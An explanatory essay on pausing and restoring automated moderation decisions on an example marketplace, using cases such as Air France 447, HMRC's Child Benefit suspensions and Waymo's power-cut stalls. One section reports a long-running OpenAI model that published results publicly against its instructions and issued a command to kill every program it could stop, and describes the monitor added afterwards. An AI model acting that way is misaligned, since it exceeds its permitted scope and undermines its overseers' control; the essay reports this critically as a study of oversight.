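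Continued outputs help engineers see whether a fault persists, but showing those outputs to reviewers distorts the measured error rate. Suppose 7% of the model's recommended bans are wrong, and the platform estimates the error rate from how often reviewers overrule the model. If reviewers accept 40% of the wrong recommendations, the measured rate is only 4.2%, ignoring correct recommendations that they overrule by mistake. Under the earlier promotion rule, which allows six errors in 200, this class would pass about 26% of the time, compared with 1% if reviewers decided without seeing the advice.

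### Guidance that kept returning on Air France 447

Some faults shut down an automatic action but leave the related advice running. This happened on Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. This account is from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

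At 2:10:05 UTC, the speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, probably after ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. Two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand, but the flight directors stayed engaged. A flight director draws crossbars on the pilot's main display to show how to steer the aircraft onto a chosen path. It advises the pilot to make the kind of control inputs that an autopilot would make itself.

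Over the next few minutes, the crossbars disappeared several times when the system could not use its data and reappeared automatically when it could. The autopilot, by contrast, would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button. When the crossbars returned at 2:10:26, they indicated how to climb at 6,000 feet a minute rather than how to hold the cruising altitude. The aircraft was already climbing at about that rate because the pilot had pulled its nose up too far.

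At 2:10:47 the crossbars returned again, now showing the pitch for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Four seconds later a stall warning sounded, meaning that the wings would soon produce too little lift. To prevent a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, but the crossbars indicated that it should go slightly up.

By then the main airspeed measurements were valid again, but the guidance was wrong because it was set to the wrong goal. Something similar could happen on the example platform after engineers repair a broken data feed. If the software has wrongly banned honest sellers or held their payouts, those actions are now in their records, and a model that treats past bans as a sign of fraud will keep giving them high fraud scores. Somebody has to correct the records before the advice resumes.

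BEA thought the pilot probably tried to follow the crossbars but could not be certain. It listed them among several possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the stall warning, and it also found serious gaps in training, so we can't tell from the accident how much harm the guidance did. BEA also thought the crossbars were more credible because they vanished and returned, which implied that they were valid whenever they were displayed.

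The procedure for unreliable airspeed included switching off the flight directors, but the crew never called for the procedure. BEA recommended reviewing whether the crew should have to act before the crossbars could return. It also wanted the crossbars to disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning. The example platform should likewise keep the advice frozen until a person restores it, even if the data feed recovers on its own.

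Software often handles missing data better than wrong data, which makes corrupted advice hard to catch automatically. During the AWS outage, customers could not use the company's support site for nearly three hours because a system that held account details was returning invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if requests to it failed, but the requests succeeded and returned wrong data, so the site relied on that data and shut out legitimate users. A feed that lists every account as one day old is similar, since every field has a value.

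### The pause in Michigan's sepsis alerts

Some software only gives advice, so stopping it means stopping the advice. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nurses had reported too many alerts, and the pause came three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalisation.

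The nurses' complaint fitted a wider pattern. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

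The researchers did not measure how many of these alerts were correct. Many may have been, because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But even a correct alert takes a nurse's time, and many hospitals' routines for responding to alerts assumed that the patient had a bacterial infection. It can therefore be worth stopping advice that its recipients cannot use, even before anybody knows whether it is wrong.

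Michigan probably lost little by pausing the alerts. A study of its patients from 2018 and 2019, summarised by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, found that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while alerting on 18% of patients. Alerts sent to a random 18% of patients would have missed about 82% of cases. But the study and the model's developer defined sepsis differently, which may have made the model look worse.

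The model seems to have kept calculating scores after the alerts stopped, since Wong and colleagues used scores up to 25 April. If so, Michigan had in effect moved the model into shadow mode, and the researchers could still study how it behaved.

### Advice that counts as a decision in law

Switching a system from acting to advising may not change the platform's legal duties. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 on SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies banks with credit scores for loan decisions. It held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that treating the score as only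 a preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in people's protection.

The case involved two organisations, whereas the example platform both calculates the scores and employs the reviewers. Still, the reasoning suggests that a court would look at how the reviewers use the scores. If they approve 99% of the recommended bans after a few seconds each, a court might well treat those bans as automated. The bans could still be legal, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent, subject to safeguards. But the platform could not avoid those requirements by pointing to its reviewers. It should therefore record how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they reject the recommendation, so that it can also tell whether freezing the action has changed anything in practice.

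### Settings between full advice and none

Shadow mode lets the platform test the model quickly. Each of the 20 reviewers takes five recent cases in which the software recommended a ban and decides them again without seeing the score. This produces 100 independent decisions in about 25 minutes and takes one reviewer-day of work in total. If the model is working normally, with 5% of its bans wrong, the reviewers will disagree with it in about seven cases, some of which will be their own mistakes. If half its bans are wrong, they will disagree in about 46. If the reviewers disagree in only about seven cases, the platform can show them the advice again within the same hour.

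The platform can also show the reviewer evidence (the buyer's report, the account's age and the payment history) without a score or recommendation. This may preserve much of the time saved if reviewers spend most of their time gathering facts. The platform should show the same facts in the same order for every case, because a model that chooses which facts to highlight can steer the reviewer almost as much as one that recommends a ban. After the Air France accident, BEA similarly asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle at which the air meets the wings, the measurement that triggers the stall warning. The display would show pilots what the aircraft was doing and let them decide how to respond.

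Explaining the software's recommendation is a poor substitute for freezing it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice.

A third option is to show the advice only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes an experiment in which physicians made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and then tried again. When the model's answer was biased, the second attempt was often no better than the first and sometimes worse, and showing the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not help. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 6 to nearly 5,900. The harm comes from physicians who switch to a worse answer, since keeping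 the same answer is a good outcome if the advice is bad and the physician was right to begin with.

The platform can prevent that by locking the reviewer's first decision. If the software disagrees, a second reviewer decides without knowing which opinion came from the software. This saves no time, but it gives the platform a chance to catch reviewers' own mistakes. In the audit example, reviewers wrongly cleared 3% of real offenders, which would be about 26 of the 855 that the software correctly bans each day. When the model is working normally, 900 recommended bans would produce about 66 disagreements, less than a day's work for one reviewer. If half the recommendations were wrong, there would be about 420 disagreements, and the platform would need four more reviewers. At that point it should hide the advice altogether.

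### Choosing by fault

Every fault in the table is a reason to freeze the action. They differ in how much the reviewers should still see.

| Fault | What to freeze | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution bug | The action only | The scores are sound, but the reviewers' own bans must also bypass the faulty software |
| Wrong threshold | The action and the recommendation; the score can stay | The score is right, but the software compares it with the wrong limit |
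| Drifted model | The action; show the advice only after the reviewer has decided | Most recommendations are still right, but nobody can tell which ones |
| Corrupted data | The action, the advice and the affected facts | The reviewer would rely on the same wrong facts as the model |
| Security breach | Everything; switch the class off and keep a copy for investigators | An intruder may have altered the scores or the reviewers' screens |
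| Unknown cause | The action and the advice, until a blind test of 100 cases | The scores may be wrong, and the test takes less than half an hour |

Two of these rows depend on the circumstances. If investigators find that an intruder got only the credential for closing accounts, the scores are sound and the platform can show them again. The row for a drifted model is a stricter version of the demotion rule, which moves a class to ordinary advice. The stricter version suits bans, but ordinary advice is better for spam, where the reviewers can't keep up.

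The platform's numbers can illustrate the row for an execution bug. Suppose that each time the software bans a seller, a bug also closes an unrelated account, and nobody notices for a day. The platform then has to find and reinstate 900 honest sellers, and each reviewer can check 100 accounts a day. The reviewers also have to decide 1,900 new cases a day. Without advice, the new cases take 19 of the 20 reviewers, and the remaining one would need nine days to reinstate everybody. If the software advises on the 900 cases it would normally decide alone, those cases take six reviewers instead of nine, leaving four free to finish the reinstatements in just over two days.

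Showing the advice leads reviewers to approve more wrongful bans, even though the model is working normally. Of the 900 bans it recommends each day, 45 are wrong. The reviewers would approve about 18 of these with the advice on screen and four or five without it. Over two days, showing the advice would add nearly 30 wrongful bans, which seems acceptable when it also lets hundreds of honest sellers return up to a week earlier. If the bug had closed only a dozen accounts, one reviewer could reinstate them in an hour, and the platform would have much less reason to show the advice.

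The case for freezing the advice as well is clearer when the data is corrupted. Suppose the broken feed lists every account as one day old, and the model therefore recommends a ban in all 1,000 ban cases that day. If 12% of the sellers are innocent, as in the earlier example, the model wrongly recommends banning 120 of them. Reviewers will ban 48 of those 120 if they see the recommendation and 12 if they don't. A recommendation that is the same for every seller can't help reviewers tell the honest from the dishonest.

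If the platform hides the recommendation, it must also remove the account's age from the reviewer's screen or mark it as unreliable until engineers have repaired the feed. A reviewer who sees that a seller with ten years of completed sales joined yesterday may well ban that seller even without a recommendation. The figure of 12 wrongful bans applies only if reviewers have correct facts.

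## Deciding cases by hand during a freeze, and restoring automation

The figure of 12 wrongful bans also assumes that reviewers decide every ban case on the day it arrives. They can do this if bans are the only frozen class, because the 1,900 cases that arrive each day are just under the 2,000 they can decide unaided. If other classes are frozen too, they fall behind.

| What is frozen | Cases reaching reviewers each day | Daily backlog growth, unaided | Daily backlog growth, with advice |
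| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans | 1,900 | None | None |
| Bans and payout holds | 4,600 | 2,600 | 1,600 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

A three-day global freeze leaves 24,000 undecided cases if reviewers work unaided, or 21,000 if they have advice. Once automation and advice return, the team can decide 3,000 cases a day. Its ordinary work takes up 1,000 of those, so it needs 12 days to clear the larger backlog and 10.5 days to clear the smaller one. If automation returns but the advice stays hidden, the team needs 24 days to clear the 24,000 cases.

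Narrowing a global freeze slows the backlog's growth much more than keeping the advice does. Advice cuts the daily growth from 8,000 cases to 7,000, while leaving the spam filter running cuts it to 2,600. To keep up during a global freeze, the platform would need 100 reviewers without advice or 67 with it, and it has 20. Advice makes more difference when the platform freezes only bans and payout holds, because it then removes over a third of the growth.

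### Which cases to decide first

Taking cases in order of arrival works badly when the queue is growing, even though it seems fair. Suppose bans and payout holds are frozen and reviewers work unaided. After about 18 hours, a new payout case would wait more than 24 hours for a reviewer. By then its hold would have expired and the platform would have paid the money, so reviewers would spend much of their time on payouts they could no longer stop.

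Reviewers do better to start with the cases where their time prevents the most harm. In a global freeze, they could decide all 1,000 ban cases and the 1,000 largest payouts each day, which takes exactly their unaided capacity. If those payouts average $500 and the other 2,000 average $50, reviewing a third of the payouts covers five-sixths of the money. If 88% of the smaller payouts are fraudulent, as in the earlier example, the platform loses about $88,000 a day by letting them through when their holds expire, compared with about $352,000 if reviewers picked payouts at random. Sorting by amount also avoids relying on the model's score, which may be what is broken.

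Under this plan, the 24,000 cases left after three days are 18,000 suspected spam posts and 6,000 small payouts that the platform has already made. The repaired filter can decide 90% of the spam cases, which leaves 1,800 for the reviewers, or less than a day of their spare capacity. The 12-day estimate applies only if people decide every waiting case. The platform should feed the filter its 16,200 old posts over several days, because sending them all at once would probably trip its circuit breaker and would be a poor first test of the repair.

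### Deadlines and notices

People affected by a freeze may have deadlines to meet. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had to extend some claimants' deadlines in autumn 2025. It had used airline travel records to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad, and it suspended payments to 23,794 of them as soon as it opened its enquiries. Many were still eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned overland through Ireland, so the records did not show their return.

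HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It gave claimants four more weeks to send evidence and let them confirm their eligibility by telephone. When it restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave people a month to respond before suspending anything. The example platform should likewise pause appeal deadlines during a freeze, since a seller with 14 days to appeal could spend most of that time waiting for a reply.

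Bad notices also create work. Claimants who had travelled to other European countries received a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions. By February, HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls about the exercise, almost one for each enquiry. If the example platform froze bans and payout holds, 4,000 people a day would be waiting for a decision. If a quarter of them called, and each call took as long as a case, the calls would take half the reviewers' unaided capacity. A short notice can prevent many of these calls by telling sellers what the platform has limited, when the limit ends, whether they need to do anything, and how to reach a person if the delay threatens their business.

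### When the human fallback is too small

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

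Over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that responders waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

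Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. A team that can handle occasional requests will fail if hundreds of cars send them at once, and a freeze overloads reviewers in the same way. Waymo has since trained its hotline staff further and introduced a way to prioritise problems. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often the remote workers used to tell a car to wait. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car.

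Some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS points out that clearing a jam may therefore require freeing particular cars first. Cases on the example platform can also depend on each other. The seller accused of not delivering concert tickets may have both a ban case and a held payout, and one reviewer should decide them together.

British air traffic control had a similar shortage of capacity on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how one unusual flight plan made the processing software shut down, and then did the same to the backup system, within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software usually processed about 800 an hour at busy times. The main control centre had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally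 used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. A second centre also had terminals, but its staff were not trained to enter full plans.

The review found no safety incidents caused by the failure, because managers limited departures to what controllers could handle. The disruption still affected over 700,000 people. The example platform could also reduce its incoming work during a freeze, for instance by pausing new seller registrations. It should also train its reviewers on every class, because the backlog figures assume that any reviewer can decide any case. If only eight of the 20 could judge payouts, then working unaided they would clear at most 800 of the 3,000 daily payout cases.

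### Keeping the fallback in use

Engineers at Amazon distrust fallbacks they rarely use. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage of Amazon's shopping site around 2001. Each web server kept a local cache of delivery times because the main database was too slow to answer every request. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The servers then overloaded the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages without delivery times.

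The article argues that such fallbacks are hard to test, often have hidden bugs and tend to make an outage worse. It recommends avoiding them or running the fallback continuously alongside the normal method. People can adapt in ways a program can't, and the article accepts that an airport needs staff with whiteboards when its display boards fail. But the advice still applies to the software, forms and permissions that reviewers need to decide cases by hand.

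People may also lose skill if software usually does part of their work. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

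The study was not randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but others may remain. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation could also explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used detection software and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. For the experienced doctors, the share fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the software had not improved these doctors' results while they used it,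 so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial also did not count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish study did. Loss of skill therefore seems a plausible but unproven risk.

Even reviewers who forget nothing may lack practice with ordinary cases, because the software normally decides those and leaves reviewers only the remaining tenth of cases. The platform can give them practice by sending them a random 5% of would-be automatic bans every day, without the score. That is 45 cases a day, or about half a reviewer's time, and the results could replace the weekly audit of 200. This daily sample doesn't test whether the team can handle 1,900 cases, so the platform should also occasionally freeze bans for a whole working day.

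### Finding the cause and replaying old cases

While reviewers work through the queue, engineers look for the cause. They should be able to feed a saved case to the faulty software and get the same wrongful ban, then feed it to the repaired version and get the right result. If they can't reproduce the fault, the errors may have stopped for some other reason and could return.

Engineers should next run several thousand old cases through the repaired software, including the cases that went wrong and many ordinary ones, since a repair can break something that used to work. They must give it each case file as it was on the day of the original decision, because a later note about a successful appeal would reveal the correct decision. They should compare the results with decisions that people made, since the old software's decisions may be wrong.

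Replaying takes little reviewing time, but it cannot show how the software will handle new kinds of fraud, so the platform also runs the software in shadow mode on current cases. During a freeze on bans, reviewers decide all 1,000 ban cases a day anyway, and the software would recommend a ban in about 900 of them. This provides about 900 comparisons a day without extra reviewing, as long as reviewers don't see the recommendations.

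### How many agreeing cases are enough

Suppose first that reviewers are always right. If the software's precision were exactly 95%, the chance that they would agree with *n* recommended bans in a row would be 0.95^*n*, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 59. So if reviewers agree with 59 recommended bans in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that precision is above 95%.

That test is short but strict. Even software with 97% precision has only a 17% chance of passing it. A test with a larger sample can allow some disagreements and still support the same claim.

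| Recommended bans compared | Disagreements allowed | Chance that software with 97% precision passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | 17% |
| 208 | 5 | 41% |
| 900 | 33 | 89% |

The platform has to choose the sample size beforehand, because if it kept sampling until it found 59 agreements in a row, poor software would eventually pass. It should also spread the 900 cases over a week, since a fault that appears only at weekends would not show up in a single weekday's cases.

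In practice reviewers make mistakes too. In the audit example they recognised 90% of wrongful bans and misjudged 3% of correct ones. If *e* is the software's error rate:

disagreement rate = 0.9 × *e* + 0.03 × (1 − *e*)

| Software's true precision | Disagreement rate | Disagreements in 900 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.0% | 27 |
| 97% | 5.6% | 50 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 66 |
| 90% | 11.7% | 105 |

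With these reviewers, even perfect software would have a 17% chance of passing the 59-case test. Software with 97% precision meets the platform's standard, but it would produce about 50 disagreements in 900 cases and exceed the limit of 33. A second reviewer should therefore check each disputed case, as in the audits, without knowing which opinion is the software's. Checking 50 cases takes one reviewer half a day.

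The second review misses the tenth of wrongful bans that the first reviewer also approved. To allow for them, the platform can lower its limit from 33 disagreements to 29 confirmed errors. If the second reviewer is always right, software with 97% precision then passes about 86% of the time.

A larger sample does not correct for mistakes that people and software make for the same reason. A model trained on reviewers' past decisions will repeat their habits, and the model and the reviewers may rely on the same wrong facts. The platform should check some cases against evidence that neither produced, such as a courier's delivery records.

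The sample must also include cases that take a long time to decide. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave monthly results for the suspended Child Benefit claims. Only 8% of the claimants whose cases had closed by the end of November were ineligible. The share rose to 41% in February and was 39% in July, when nearly all the cases had closed. Eligible people presumably answered quickly, while cases without a reply stayed open for months. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that HMRC treated 5,600 people who had not responded as having left the country, so the final figure rests partly on an assumption. If the example platform compared only the cases that reviewers had closed quickly, its estimate of the software's precision could be as misleading as the November figure.

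### Restoring automation in steps

After a global freeze, the spam filter should usually return first. It takes 5,400 cases a day off the reviewers, and its mistakes are the easiest to undo. Within each class, the platform starts with a small share of the cases, once the people responsible for a restart have approved it. For bans, the steps might look like this:

| Share of bans restored | Automatic bans a day | Bans audited a day | Reviewers' total cases a day | Breaker trips at (bans an hour) | Wrongful bans before it trips |
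| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 1,900 | 12 | 8 |
| 25% | 225 | 100 | 1,775 | 22 | 13 |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 1,550 | 40 | 21 |
| 100% | 900 | 100 | 1,100 | 60 | 23 |

The first step tests the parts that shadow mode leaves out, such as the software that closes accounts and writes to sellers. It saves no work, because reviewers recheck every automatic ban. The platform should choose the 10% at random, because restoring automation only for the highest-scoring cases would make the results look better than those of later steps.

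The first breaker limit is more than three times the normal rate because a limit of twice that rate would trip too often by chance, as it would in quiet hours. Under the first limit, a runaway job can still close only about eight accounts, compared with 38 at the usual limit of 75. The platform can return to 75 after a month at full volume without problems. Each move to a larger share should also meet the stricter standard for promotion, while one bad audit is enough to go back a step.

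Only the volume should change from one step to the next. HMRC's trouble began when it changed the process while expanding a successful pilot. During the pilot in 2024, staff checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC used temporary staff for the expansion and considered the check too complicated for them at the start. It also searched five years of travel data instead of one, so the pilot's results were a poor guide to how the expansion would go.

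HMRC restarted more carefully in March 2026. It restored the payroll check, added quality checks and follow-up calls to claimants, and opened at most 50 cases a week at first, then at most 100 from the second half of April. It had opened almost 4,100 by 27 July, so it must have gone well beyond 100 a week by then, and it has since returned to normal operation. Marks reports that almost half of the claimants in the roughly 650 closed cases were ineligible, a better result than the first time. But about 84% of the new cases were still open, and the earlier results changed a great deal as cases closed.

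### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI followed a similar sequence in 2026 with a model that can work on a problem for hours or days. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), the model took actions during a limited internal trial that earlier tests had not predicted. In one case it published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only in an internal chat. OpenAI then paused internal access.

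OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

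OpenAI then restored limited access with deliberately cautious settings, which it later adjusted to reduce unnecessary interruptions. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The sequence is sensible, but there is little published evidence that it worked. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, or how many actions the safeguards caught and missed. Safeguards designed in response to certain incidents should do well on those incidents, so a replay of cases the designers hadn't seen would be more convincing. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran, so "low severity" seems too mild a rating.

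The return also covered only one use of one model. In August OpenAI paused other work. It later wrote that the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence of Astra's cybersecurity abilities had prompted the pause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI then assessed individual tasks before letting them resume. Many stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems, and safety research had priority. The example platform should likewise treat a successful restart of bans as evidence about bans only.

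### Correcting decisions made before the stop

Fixing the software does not help the people it has already harmed. The platform also has to work out when the fault began, which may be long before the first complaint, and list every decision the fault could have affected. Records of model versions and data feeds make this possible.

Suppose a faulty model version doubled the share of wrongful bans to 10% and ran for four weeks before the freeze. It banned 25,200 accounts, 2,520 of them wrongly. Once automation is back, the reviewers can recheck 1,000 old bans a day unaided on top of their ordinary work, so checking all 25,200 would take about 25 days.

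The repaired software can shorten this by scoring the old cases again. Suppose it no longer recommends a ban for 80% of the wrongly banned sellers and 5% of the others. Reviewers can then check those 3,150 accounts first, in just over three days. They include 2,016 of the 2,520 wrongful bans. About 500 wrongly banned sellers remain among the other 22,050 accounts. The platform should check those more slowly, and tell their owners about the fault so that anyone with a strong case can ask to go first.

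Some decisions are safe to reverse without waiting for a reviewer. HMRC ran a simplified payroll check on claims it had already suspended and automatically restored some payments. By mid-November, about 40% of eligible claimants had their payments restored this way. The Public Accounts Committee notes that in January HMRC reported that it had reinstated payments in over 70% of the initial cases, but by July it had confirmed only about 61% of claimants as eligible. Some people may therefore have received payments again before HMRC found them ineligible. The example platform could reopen accounts with years of completed sales and cap their payouts until a reviewer has checked them.

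Reopening an account does not make up for everything the seller lost. HMRC apologised to claimants, backdated their payments and offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people, out of roughly 14,000 confirmed as eligible. The low level of complaints and compensation, which HMRC cites as a good sign, may partly reflect how few people had the time or evidence to claim. The example platform already has records of how long each account was closed and what the seller usually earned, so it could refund fees and offer a standard payment without asking for proof.

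The platform also has to correct every copy of the decision. If it reported a seller to a bank or a shared fraud database, it must withdraw the report. It must also remove the wrongful ban from the history that the model uses.

The same fault may also have cleared real fraudsters, and the platform should look for them too. But the sellers flagged by the repaired software may have done nothing new since they were approved, and some will be honest sellers whom it misjudges. A reviewer should therefore decide each case, and the seller should have a chance to respond before the platform closes an account it had approved.
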